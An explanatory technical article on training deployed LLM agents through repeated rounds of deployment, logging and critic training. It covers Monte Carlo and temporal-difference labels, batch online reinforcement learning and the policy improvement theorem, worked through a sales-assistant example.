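# Improving deployed LLM agents in rounds: policy evaluation, policy improvement and the need for fresh data

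## What is the deploy, collect and retrain loop?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model holds a conversation, or works through a task in many steps, and chooses each message or action based on what came before. Developers can keep improving an agent in rounds after its release. In each round, they deploy the current version, log its finished interactions, and train a second model on those logs to predict how an interaction will turn out. They then adjust the agent to favour replies with good predicted outcomes, and deploy the adjusted version to start the next round.

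One round is rarely enough, because the adjusted agent writes different replies, and a predictor trained on the old replies may be wrong about the new ones. How quickly the predictor becomes inaccurate, and how much fresh data is needed to correct it, largely determine what the method costs and how much it can improve the agent.

### One round with a sales assistant

Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO*, describe a sales assistant for businesses that deal with customers by text message. In their made-up example, someone has seen an advertisement for a renovation firm and writes that they are thinking of redoing the kitchen and perhaps a bathroom. The assistant could ask a bland question about the project. It could go straight to materials and styles, or it could ask about plans for the kitchen and work towards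 an offer. All of these are reasonable messages. What the firm wants, though, is a sale or a phone number, and whether it gets one becomes clear only at the end, perhaps ten messages later. (In the original design the assistant only suggests messages, which staff can send, edit or ignore. An assistant that writes to customers directly makes a simpler illustration.)

Version 0 might be an ordinary language model with a page of instructions. Suppose the firm gives it to a share of incoming customers for a month without changing it. The firm then has several thousand complete conversations, each with a record of whether the customer bought. Engineers use these to train the predictor, which takes a conversation up to some point plus the assistant's next reply and estimates whether the customer will buy. They then keep the predictor fixed and train the assistant. The assistant drafts new replies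 to situations from the logs, without any customer seeing them. The predictor scores the drafts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

If version 0's questions about the kitchen led to sales more often than its bland questions did, version 1 will ask about the kitchen far more. It may also ask follow-ups about layout or budget that version 0 hardly ever wrote, and the predictor's scores for these are extrapolations. The firm now runs an A/B test, in which a random share of customers get version 1 and the rest keep version 0. Jiang and colleagues use the test both to measure whether sales went up and to collect conversations for training the next predictor.

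### The decision process, turn by turn

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, the standard description of this kind of problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a rule for how one state leads to the next, a reward and a discount factor.

For the sales assistant, the state $s_t$ is the whole conversation up to the customer's latest message. Customers react to finished messages, so the action $a_t$ is a complete reply, although a developer could also treat each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model writes as an action. Each reply is one turn. The customer then writes back or falls silent, which determines the next state. Nobody has a formula for that step, so the developer can only sample it, one real conversation at a time. For an agent that operates a computer, the next state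 comes from the output of a program or web page instead. The reward is 1 when the customer buys and 0 at every other point. The conversation ends with the purchase or when either side stops writing. A trajectory is the full record of the conversation, from first message to outcome.

Treating the history as the state is partly a workaround. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) point out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that a system dealing with users cannot observe their mental state, and that adding the history to its input is a common remedy. But two customers with very different budgets can still type identical messages, so even a perfect predictor could give only an average over customers whose conversations have been the same so far.

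The agent itself is a policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability in each situation. Those probabilities make up its response distribution. The return from turn $t$ is the total reward from there to the end $T$ of the trajectory, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} r_T$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a sale straight after the assistant's fifth reply, the fifth reply has a return of 1, the fourth 0.95, and the first about 0.81. In a conversation without a sale, every reply has a return of 0. The first reply therefore gets credit for a sale it may have had little to do with, and a developer needs many conversations to tell which openings help and which just happened to come before a sale.

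Two averages of the return do most of the work in what reinforcement learning does next. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the textbook definitions, which in the present notation are

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right],$$

where policy $\pi$ writes every reply that these conditions leave open. The value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return to expect from a situation. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the agent sends reply $a$ now and $\pi$ carries on afterwards. Averaging $Q$ over the policy's own replies gives $V$:

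$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

A critic, or Q-function, is a learned model that estimates $Q^{\pi}$, like the predictor in the sales example. Policy evaluation is using the critic to estimate how well the current policy does after each possible reply. Policy improvement is changing the policy so that it prefers replies with higher scores.

As an invented example of how the two fit together, suppose the critic scores the kitchen question at 0.30 and the bland question at 0.18, and version 0 sends them 60% and 40% of the time. The value of the situation is the weighted average, 0.252. If training shifts the split to 90% and 10%, the average rises to 0.288. The gain is real only if the critic's two scores are right. Over-optimisation is when training keeps raising the score while actual sales stall or fall.

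The usual measure of how far training has moved a policy $\pi$ to a new policy $\pi'$ is the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and about 0.23 for the shift from 60/40 to 90/10. Developers often penalise it during training to keep the new policy near the old one. This guards against poor coverage, where the logs lack the replies and situations on which developers will use the critic. If a policy nearly always writes the same reply, its logs have poor coverage from the start. Jiang and colleagues note that a critic trained on such a policy's conversations would be reliable for only a handful of replies.

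Data are on-policy if they come from the policy being evaluated or trained, and off-policy if they come from any other policy. For example, logs from version 0 are on-policy for evaluating version 0 but off-policy for evaluating version 1.

### Critics and reward models

Much of the published evidence on this problem concerns reward models, which are closely related to critics. Like a critic, a reward model takes a conversation and a reply and outputs a number, but its number represents the quality of that one reply, usually as judged by people who compared pairs of replies. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual setup in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a single-step problem, with one score for the whole reply, no discounting and no account of later turns. A rater might well prefer a warm, thorough answer that leaves the renovation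 customer with nothing more to ask. If such answers tend to end conversations without a sale, an accurate critic would give them a low score.

Reward models and critics also have different training targets. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, gives a common loss for reward models, $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$. Here $r(x,y)$ is the score the model gives to reply $y$ for prompt $x$, $y_c$ is the reply the rater chose, $y_r$ is the one the rater rejected, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Minimising the loss pushes the chosen reply's score above the rejected one's. A critic can instead learn by regression to predict the returns in the logs.

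Findings about reward models still bear on critics, because developers build and use the two in much the same way. Both learn from a finite set of replies, and a policy is then trained to produce replies that they score highly. Jiang and colleagues fit their critic with standard reward-model procedures. If a reward model misjudges replies unlike those in its training data, a critic will probably do so as well. A critic can also be wrong about a familiar reply, because $Q^{\pi}$ refers to a particular policy. Its prediction may assume that version 0 will write the later replies when version 1 now writes them. Numerical findings about reward models transfer less well to critics. A rater's label concerns the reply in front of them, whereas a sale ten messages later depends on much else, so the amount of data that keeps a reward model accurate may be far too little for a critic.

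### Online, offline and batch online training

In fully online training, the policy learns from a stream of its own interactions and changes continually, in the extreme case after every one. Levine and colleagues contrast this with offline training, in which the developer collects the dataset once, trains the policy on it without any contact with customers, and deploys it only when training is over. Online training always has fresh on-policy data, but it constantly exposes customers to untested changes. Offline training avoids that and can use years of old logs. However, customers see the new policy's replies only after training has ended, too late for the policy to learn from their reactions. The developer therefore has to keep the policy close to the behaviour in the logs or rely on the critic's estimates for replies the logs don't cover.

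In batch online training, a fixed policy collects a large batch of data, the developer retrains it offline, and the new version collects the next batch. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) adopts this setting for language models because updating them is expensive. *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025) studied the same scheme in robots and found that policies made much better use of the robots' own attempts when guided by a Q-function trained on all the data so far.

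Live products usually end up with this loop for practical reasons. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that real systems rarely come with a good simulator, so the training data have to come from the system itself, where every experiment has a cost and a drop in performance can be very expensive. Owners often require a new policy to meet a minimum standard before it runs, and a pause between rounds gives them time to check. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, add that a bad policy does more damage when the size of the next batch depends on how well earlier policies performed. For example, a sales assistant that drives customers away has fewer conversations to learn from. Sometimes rounds are the only option. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *MBCAL*, a paper from the Chinese search company Baidu, report that continual updating is typically not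 achievable in real recommender systems.

These arguments for large, infrequent batches concern cost and risk. They don't show that an agent learns better that way, and a developer who could safely shorten the rounds would have fresher data.

### Where the loop came from

The practice of alternating evaluation and improvement goes back to a mail-order problem. In the 1950s Ronald Howard, then at MIT, studied which Sears, Roebuck customers should get catalogues. Howard (2002) recalls that the model had about 50 states, with transitions every season, and a reward equal to the profit from each transition minus the cost of the catalogues. Because a mailing also affected what customers did in later seasons, the best policy differed from the one with the highest immediate return. It was predicted to raise profitability by a few percent, or several million dollars a year, and results from the full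 customer base closely matched the prediction. Howard had found this policy with a slow numerical method. He suspected there was a more direct one, found it after about six months, and published it in 1960 as policy iteration.

In the textbook section *Policy Iteration*, evaluation solves a set of linear equations, one for each state, and improvement then picks the action with the highest $Q$ in every state. Howard could repeat these steps by calculation alone, without going back to the customers, because Sears's records had already supplied the transition probabilities. Developers have no such table of probabilities for conversations, so they have to estimate $Q$ from samples. The LLM version of the method needs new data between rounds because those samples come from whichever policy was running at the time.

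By 2019, researchers working on live services called the repeated version growing-batch reinforcement learning. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote it as a short algorithm that trains a policy on the existing logs, deploys it, and trains the next policy on the data the deployed one collects. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a proof of concept with two rounds on a single task, building a tower to a person's instructions. The first round started from 55,000 episodes with an agent that had learned by imitation.

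The same year, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the loop to a chat assistant at Anthropic, training new reward models and policies roughly every week. Their reward models had become less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to having too few examples of such good replies. So they had crowdworkers talk to the best policy so far and compare its replies, added these comparisons to the old ones, and retrained the reward models and policies from scratch. They called this "iterated online" training, though by the usual definitions it is batch online. Because RLHF tends to make a policy's replies less varied, they deployed several snapshots at once to keep the data diverse.

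Bai and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from their early models, and another on the same number split evenly among early models, models that picked the best of several drafts, and policies from the loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the gain did not come from having more data. The test covered only helpfulness, and it cannot separate the effect of the loop from the effect of picking the best of several drafts.

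*Llama 2* argued more directly for regular collection a year later. Meta gathered human preferences in weekly batches, more than a million comparisons in all, and trained five successive RLHF versions of its chat model. As the model improved, its replies changed, and the report warns that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" unless it trains on the new replies. Meta therefore collected fresh preferences on the latest model before each round of tuning. The report doesn't measure the drop in accuracy, but later production figures are consistent with the warning. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes Meta's work on engaging chat characters, reward models picked the preferred reply in later batches of interactive chats only 50 to 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

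These chat systems returned to Howard's rounds but ignored later states, because their reward models scored one reply at a time. Jiang and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a critic of the whole conversation, which brings later states back into the evaluation. Agents that operate computers are now trained in rounds too. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) collects new demonstrations for tasks the latest model still fails, and drops practice tasks that have become too easy or remain out of reach. Each round of supervised training starts from the same earlier checkpoint, so improvements carry over through the data rather than the previous agent's weights.

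## How do finished conversations become a critic?

To train a critic, a developer needs examples that pair a situation and a reply with a number for the critic to predict. The logs already contain the situations and replies, but they give only one outcome for each conversation, and the critic needs a number for every reply the agent sent. In their method, Iterative PPO (IterPO), Jiang and colleagues use the simplest approach, which is to wait until a conversation has ended and then label each reply with the return that actually followed it. Researchers call this Monte Carlo evaluation, after the general practice of estimating an average from random samples.

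### Labelling every reply

When the only reward, $R$, arrives straight after the agent's last reply, its $n$-th, the return from reply $t$ reduces to

$$G_t = \gamma^{\,n-t} R$$

In one of the tasks that Jiang and colleagues use to test IterPO, a language model sells goods from real Craigslist listings to a second language model. The reward is the agreed price divided by the listing price, or 0 if there is no deal, so a 40-dollar item that goes for 32 dollars earns 0.8. If the deal comes on the seller's fourth turn and the discount factor is 0.9, the labels are:

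| Seller's turn | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9³ × 0.8 | 0.583 |
| 2 | 0.9² × 0.8 | 0.648 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

All four labels come from one sale, so a clumsy second message that the buyer forgave still gets 0.648.

The discount also affects which conversations count as good. If the seller had accepted 28 dollars on its second turn, its first reply would have got 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is more than the 0.583 it gets for the better price two turns later. A shop that cares about price but not speed should therefore set the discount factor closer to 1.

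### Fitting the critic to the labels

The critic learns by regression. With squared error, the usual choice, training looks for the critic $Q_\phi$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Q_\phi(s_i,a_i)-G_i\big)^2$$

where $G_i$ is the label of reply $a_i$ in situation $s_i$, and $N$ is the number of labelled replies. The best prediction under squared error is the average. If a reply led to a return of 0.72 half the time and 0 the other half, the best single score for it is 0.36, which is exactly what the definition of $Q^{\pi}$ asks for. Real conversations almost never repeat word for word, though, so in practice the critic averages over conversations that look alike to its neural network.

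In IterPO, Jiang and colleagues build the critic from a copy of the policy's own language model, which they compress to 4 bits per weight and freeze. The copy processes the conversation and the reply, and a small two-layer network, the value head, turns the copy's internal state at the last token into a score. Training adjusts only the value head, which has a little under a million weights for the 7-billion-parameter model in the main experiments.

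A small head suits the amount of data. Each round of the experiments produces 400 conversations, and in the Craigslist task the seller writes at most five messages in each after a scripted opening. The critic therefore has no more than 2,000 labelled replies to learn from, and a full-size network could memorise them. However, the head can use only the distinctions the frozen model already makes. If that model represents a polite brush-off and a real request for time to think in much the same way, it will be hard to train the head to score them differently.

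Other developers train the whole critic. For an agent that works in a computer terminal, *T1* (2026) uses a second full-size copy of the model as the critic, replacing the part that produces words with one that outputs a single number. A full-size critic typically doubles the memory that training needs (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey). Some evidence suggests that much of this capacity is unnecessary. *VETTA* (2026) kept only the early layers of its critic and still performed strongly on two simulated benchmarks, ALFWorld and WebShop, with much less computing time. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) replaced the small language model underlying its critic with another of a different design, and the learning curves were the same after an initial phase. Neither result comes from real customers, whose messages may well be harder to interpret.

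Errors also matter less in most of these critics than in IterPO's. The critics in *T1*, *VETTA* and *Turn-PPO* (2025), which makes one prediction per turn, estimate the value $V$ of a situation. Training compares that estimate with the agent's actual return to see whether its replies did better than expected. *Le Critique* (2026) explains that if the labels are full returns, a poor estimate used this way makes the policy's updates noisier but doesn't bias them. IterPO's policy trains on newly drafted replies that no customer ever sees, so it has no actual return to compare with. The critic's score is the reward, so any error in it directly affects what the policy learns.

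Jiang and colleagues refit the critic from scratch in every round, using only that round's returns. This keeps the labels matched to the current policy, but a firm's older conversations, possibly most of those it has, contribute nothing to the new critic.

### Why the conversations have to be complete

A Monte Carlo label depends on a conversation's outcome, which may not be known for days. Suppose half of a firm's conversations finish within a day, and 60% of those end in a sale. The other half take a week, and 20% of those end in a sale, so the true success rate is 40%. If an engineer builds the dataset after one day, dropping the unfinished conversations gives an estimate of 60%, and counting them as failures gives 30%.

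An error that affected every reply equally would do little harm, because the policy only needs to know which replies are better. But some replies end conversations sooner than others, so the error differs between them. Suppose the figures above are for conversations in which the agent asks a careful question about the customer's budget, while a blunt "would you like to book?" settles every conversation within a day and sells 35% of the time. The budget question is better by five points (40% against 35%). After one day, with open conversations counted as failures, it looks worse by five points (30% against 35%), and the policy would learn to be blunt. Dropping the open conversations gets the order right but inflates the gap to 25 points.

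The remedy is to select conversations by when they started. If nearly all conversations finish within a week, the firm can use every conversation that began at least a week ago, however it ended, and leave out all later ones, even those that have already closed. The firm must then either delay each round by a week or go without the last week's data.

"Finished" also needs a definition. A customer can end a sales conversation by not replying, which leaves no clear end point. Someone has to choose a cutoff, such as three days without a message, after which the conversation counts as no sale. A customer who comes back on the fourth day and buys will then have the wrong label. Jiang and colleagues' simulations avoid this problem by limiting negotiations to ten turns and scoring any that end without a deal as 0. That is fair in a game where the limit is one of the rules, but a live product with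 the same limit would label customers who need more than ten turns as lost sales.

Agents that operate devices have the same problem on a shorter timescale. Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, train an agent on cloud-hosted Android phones, some of which respond much more slowly than others. When enough data has arrived for an update, the system uses only the completed trajectories and keeps the others for later. Beechey and colleagues avoid cutting the unfinished trajectories short and having the critic estimate the rest, because this would bias the value estimates. They also distinguish between an agent running out of steps and a phone losing its connection, and don't penalise the agent for a lost connection. Developers of other agents could copy this, since a crash in the middle of a task is little evidence of whether the last action was good.

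### How noisy the labels are

With complete conversations, Monte Carlo labels are right on average, but any single label is a poor estimate. If a reply gives a 50% chance of a sale, its label is either 0 or 1 rather than 0.5 (ignoring the discount).

Statisticians have a standard formula for how many outcomes it takes to tell two such replies apart. To distinguish a reply that sells 50% of the time from one that sells 55%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of conversations needed for each reply is about

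$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times 0.5^2}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome, which is about 0.5 when both results are equally likely, and $\Delta$ is the gap to detect. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. Halving the gap quadruples the number of conversations needed. The same relative improvement also takes more conversations to detect when the success rate is low. Going from 2% to 2.2% is a 10% relative improvement, just like going from 50% to 55%, but detecting it takes about 80,000 conversations for each reply.

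A critic doesn't have to pass this test for every pair of replies, because a policy can improve on average even if the critic gets many individual comparisons wrong. The critic can also pool thousands of loosely similar messages, but pooling can't add information that isn't in the outcomes. The 2,000 labels from a round of 400 conversations contain only 400 independent results, because all the labels from one conversation depend on the same outcome.

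Part of the noise comes from users. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, point out that users with the same goal may word their requests differently and interact in different styles. This variation, combined with a single reward at the end of the conversation, makes it slow to learn values from data. To address this, they train another model to divide the final reward among the turns.

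More data will average out luck, but it won't correct outcomes that the firm records wrongly. Jiang and colleagues count a conversation as a success if the customer says in the chat that they will buy or shares their contact details. Either a classifier or the business reports this. If the classifier misses customers who say yes in an unusual way, the critic will learn that whatever leads to such answers doesn't work, and training on ten times as many conversations will only reinforce this error.

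Noise also makes it hard to tell whether a critic is any good. *T1* tracks explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the critic's predictions account for. Zero means the critic does no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means it does worse. In exploratory runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, explained variance was −39 when the critic's learning rate was 10 times the policy's, and rose to 0.11 when the ratio was 20. The measure is good for detecting a broken critic but less useful for recognising an accurate one. If half of all situations have a 40% chance of a sale and the other half 60%, a critic that knew these chances exactly would explain only 4% of the variance, since the rest is chance. A sales team therefore can't tell from a value of 0.04 alone whether the critic is bad or the customers are unpredictable.

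### Learning from the next turn instead

Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait for the outcome. It labels a reply using the critic's own estimate of how things stand one turn later. In the simplest version, SARSA (named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action), the label for reply $t$ is

$$y_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

If the critic currently scores the seller's second reply in the Craigslist sale at 0.5, the first reply gets a label of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 instead of 0.583. The label would still have been 0.45 if the buyer had walked away on the fourth turn. Building labels from the critic's own predictions is called bootstrapping.

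A made-up example shows how much noise this can remove. Suppose half of the customers who get the renovation firm's usual opening send a photo of their kitchen, and a new opening raises that to 55%. Customers who send a photo buy 20% of the time, and the others never buy. The new opening raises sales from 10% to 11%, and detecting that from sales alone would take about 14,700 conversations per opening. But if the critic has already learned from all the firm's conversations that a photo means a 20% chance of a sale, detecting the increase in photos is enough, and that takes about 1,570 conversations per opening. This saving depends on the new opening affecting sales only through photos. If the extra photos come mostly from people who were never going to buy, 20% is too high for them, and the critic will overrate the opening unless it can identify those people from the transcripts.

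*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) explains why TD can estimate values more accurately than Monte Carlo. Monte Carlo estimates a situation's value using only the trajectories that went through it, while TD also uses other trajectories that reached the same later situations. TD's advantage therefore grows as paths merge more often. As the sample grows, the ratio of TD's squared error to Monte Carlo's approaches a coefficient that measures how little the paths merge. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) gives theoretical support for using TD when the event is rare, as a sale often is.

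When the state is the whole transcript, two conversations that start differently never reach the same state, even if both customers end up asking for the same quote. TD then has an advantage only if the critic's network has learned what the two transcripts have in common and so gives them similar scores. A language model might do this well, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

### Reusing old conversations

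TD can also learn from earlier versions' logs. A Monte Carlo label from version 0 includes the effects of everything version 0 said afterwards, and nobody can rerun that conversation with version 1. The record of a single step stays useful for longer because it contains only a situation, a reply and the customer's response, which doesn't depend on which version would have spoken next.

The critic in *ArCHer* exploits this with two learned functions. One, $Q$, scores a reply, and its target is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation:

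$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, V(s')$$

The other, $V$, learns the average $Q$ score of the current policy's replies in a given situation. In training, the current policy drafts replies to old situations from the logs, and $Q$ scores them. Training uses the customers' reactions from the old data but updates the assumption about who speaks next.

In a game of Twenty Questions against a simulated opponent, Zhou and colleagues found that PPO, a standard algorithm that discards its data after each update, needed more than 100,000 samples to reach a score that *ArCHer* reached with fewer than 1,000. The two methods differ in more than their use of old data, so the hundredfold gap doesn't isolate the effect of using TD instead of Monte Carlo. A narrower test on a similar game, Guess My City, varied how many past games the method could draw on. Training was unstable with only the latest 48 games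 and became steadier with more, until adding old data made no further difference.

Reusing the critic's predictions as labels can make training unstable. If the critic overrates the third reply by 0.2, the second reply's label is 0.18 too high and the first's is 0.162 too high, and neither label includes the final outcome, which could correct the error. Each round of training also changes the predictions used to make the next labels. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that TD converges to the right values, under suitable conditions, when it stores a separate number for each state, but that it can diverge with nonlinear models such as neural networks. Zhou and colleagues use the usual safeguards. They compute labels with slowly updated copies of the networks, and they train two critics independently and use the lower score to counter the tendency to overestimate. Jiang and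 colleagues prefer plain regression partly because it avoids these extra components and the tuning they need.

Without new data, the drafts that $V$ averages over are a weak point, because they may be unlike any reply the critic was trained on. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is a common alternative. In its usual form it uses only logged replies and replaces the average with a value weighted towards the better ones. With its main setting at 0.9, a logged reply that scores above the current estimate gets nine times the weight of one that scores equally far below. If the logs contain two replies equally often, with scores of 0.2 and 0.6, SARSA would value the situation at 0.4 and IQL at 0.56. IQL therefore estimates how well a more selective policy could do, rather than how well the policy that wrote the logs does. This estimate helps with choosing replies but is a poor forecast of how the deployed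 version will do.

The choice between IQL and SARSA may not matter much in practice. In an offline version of Twenty Questions, where the agent loses a point for each question that doesn't find the word, Zhou and colleagues got an average score of −14.1 with IQL and −14.5 with SARSA, using the same method to train the policy. When they kept IQL but changed how the policy learned from it, the score fell to −20, the lowest possible.

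### When the extra trouble is worth it

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of label comes from video games. In *TD or not TD*, Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018) trained agents to collect health kits in a 3D maze and changed one feature of the task at a time. Monte Carlo did as well as TD when rewards were rare, and better when rewards were late or noisy or the maze's appearance kept changing. Amiranashvili and colleagues think this is because real outcomes are a more reliable signal for learning to interpret complicated input, whereas TD's labels depend partly on the critic's own predictions. Transcripts are complicated input too, so the same may be true of LLM critics, although a pretrained model starts out understanding far more than these agents did.

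When the reward came only at the end of an episode, TD scored 75.9 and Monte Carlo 43.3. This result doesn't carry over to sales conversations, because the Monte Carlo agent predicted rewards at most 32 steps ahead, so most of its training examples never included the final reward. IterPO's labels always run to the end of the conversation. A finding about length does carry over. Agents that mixed the two methods did best when they used about 20 steps of real rewards and then the critic's estimate. Using more steps of real rewards made them worse, probably because the sum of many random rewards varies so much.

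A label of this mixed kind counts $k$ turns of real rewards before it bootstraps:

$$y_t^{(k)} = r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} + \gamma^{k}\, Q(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

With $k=1$ this is SARSA, and with $k$ large enough to reach the end it is the Monte Carlo label. In a negotiation with five replies, there is little to gain from choosing a $k$ that stops short of the end. There is more to gain when an agent takes 200 actions before anyone knows whether it succeeded, because each outcome then reflects 200 choices and the chance events between them.

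*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how episode length affects the usefulness of a critic, from more than 1,200 training runs. It compares PPO, which used a critic and bootstrapped from it to varying degrees, with GRPO, which has no critic and compares the final rewards of several attempts at the same task. On a simple task, balancing a simulated pendulum, GRPO was ahead at every batch size when episodes lasted 5 steps. When they lasted 200 steps, GRPO needed 65,536 episodes per update to match the versions of PPO that bootstrapped more lightly. On a harder task, making a simulated animal run for 200 steps, those versions were still ahead at that batch size, while PPO with heavy bootstrapping lost its lead at much smaller ones. The long tasks therefore favoured moderate bootstrapping. These results concern how the policy uses the critic, since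 Wei and colleagues trained the critic itself on full Monte Carlo returns throughout.

Other recent work on language models also avoids bootstrapping. *Le Critique* trains its critics on full returns and advises against relying on bootstrapped estimates in general because they are biased. *T1* uses no bootstrapping or discounting, even for long terminal tasks. These teams can tolerate noisier estimates because they can run a task again whenever they need another sample. A firm with a few hundred customers a month can't do that, so it has more to gain from TD's reuse of old data.

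Jiang and colleagues themselves suggest TD methods for interactions that are long or highly random. They also ran a version of *ArCHer* whose critic had the same frozen model and small head as IterPO's, and it did worse in nearly every comparison. But that version also trained its policy by a different method, so the result doesn't show which kind of label makes the better critic. A firm with long conversations and few customers could test this on its own logs by training one critic on Monte Carlo labels and another on mixed ones, then checking which better predicts the outcomes of completed conversations that neither has seen.

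## Why does improving single replies improve the whole conversation?

IterPO trains the agent one reply at a time, without simulating the rest of the conversation. The critic's score assumes that version 0 will write all the later replies, but after deployment version 1 will write them. The policy improvement theorem, the classical result behind policy iteration, shows that this mismatch does no harm if the scores are right. Jiang and colleagues, who don't present the theorem as new, mainly argue that it lets developers of multi-turn agents use the mature existing tools for training single replies.

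### The theorem and its proof

Let $\pi$ be version 0 and $\pi'$ version 1. Theorem 3.2 in IterPO supposes that in every situation $s$,

$$\sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\ge\; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The left side averages $Q^{\pi}$ over version 1's replies and the right side over version 0's. The theorem implies that $V^{\pi'}(s_0) \ge V^{\pi}(s_0)$ for any opening situation $s_0$, so version 1 does at least as well as version 0 over whole conversations.

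To see why, imagine that version 1 writes the first $k$ replies of a conversation and version 0 writes the rest. Raising $k$ by one replaces a single reply, and version 0 still writes everything after it. This is the case that $Q^{\pi}$ describes, so the condition guarantees that the replacement doesn't lower the expected return. If we start from $k=0$ and raise $k$ one reply at a time until version 1 writes the whole conversation, the expected return ends up at least as high as version 0's.

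The formal proof does the same with the advantage, $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, which measures how much better a reply is than version 0's average in that situation. In the renovation example, the kitchen question scored 0.30 and the average was 0.252, so the kitchen question's advantage is 0.048.

Now let version 1 write a whole conversation, and number the turns from 0. $Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, so

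$$\mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t)\right].$$

Multiply each turn's equation by $\gamma^t$ and add them up. Nearly all the $V^{\pi}$ terms cancel. For example, turn 0 contributes $+\gamma V^{\pi}(s_1)$ and turn 1 contributes $-\gamma V^{\pi}(s_1)$. A finished conversation has a value of 0, so all that remains is $-V^{\pi}(s_0)$ and the discounted rewards, whose expected sum is $V^{\pi'}(s_0)$ because version 1 wrote the conversation:

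$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

This is the performance difference lemma, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) traces to Kakade and Langford (2002). The derivation here follows *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025).

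One step remains. Averaged over version 1's replies, the advantage in situation $s$ is

$$g(s) = \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

because the second sum is just $V^{\pi}(s)$. The theorem's condition says that $g(s)$ is never negative. The difference between the two versions is then a sum of terms that are all zero or more, which proves the theorem.

Jiang and colleagues use a more compact form of the lemma. If $\Delta V$ stands for the difference in value between version 1 and version 0 from the opening situation, it amounts to

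$$\Delta V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(s)\, g(s), \qquad d(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid s_0, \pi').$$

Here $P(s_t = s \mid s_0, \pi')$ is the chance that version 1 is in situation $s$ at turn $t$, and $d(s)$ is the weighted sum of these chances over all turns, with less weight on later turns. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights sum to 1, and dividing by it outside the sum restores the original scale.

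Suppose the scores in the renovation example are exact, so that the shift from a 60/40 to a 90/10 split is a real gain of 0.036. If the conversation has one more reply, and version 1's reply is better by 0.05 in every situation that can follow, the total gain is 0.036 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0835. The developer can add the two gains even though nobody has tested the two changes together.

The words "in every situation" matter because $d$ depends on where version 1 takes the conversation, while training uses situations from version 0's logs. Suppose version 1's opening leads 40% of customers to ask about paying in instalments, which they rarely did before. If version 1 does 0.1 worse than version 0 on that question and equally well in all other second-turn situations, the loss is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.038, slightly more than the gain from the better opening.

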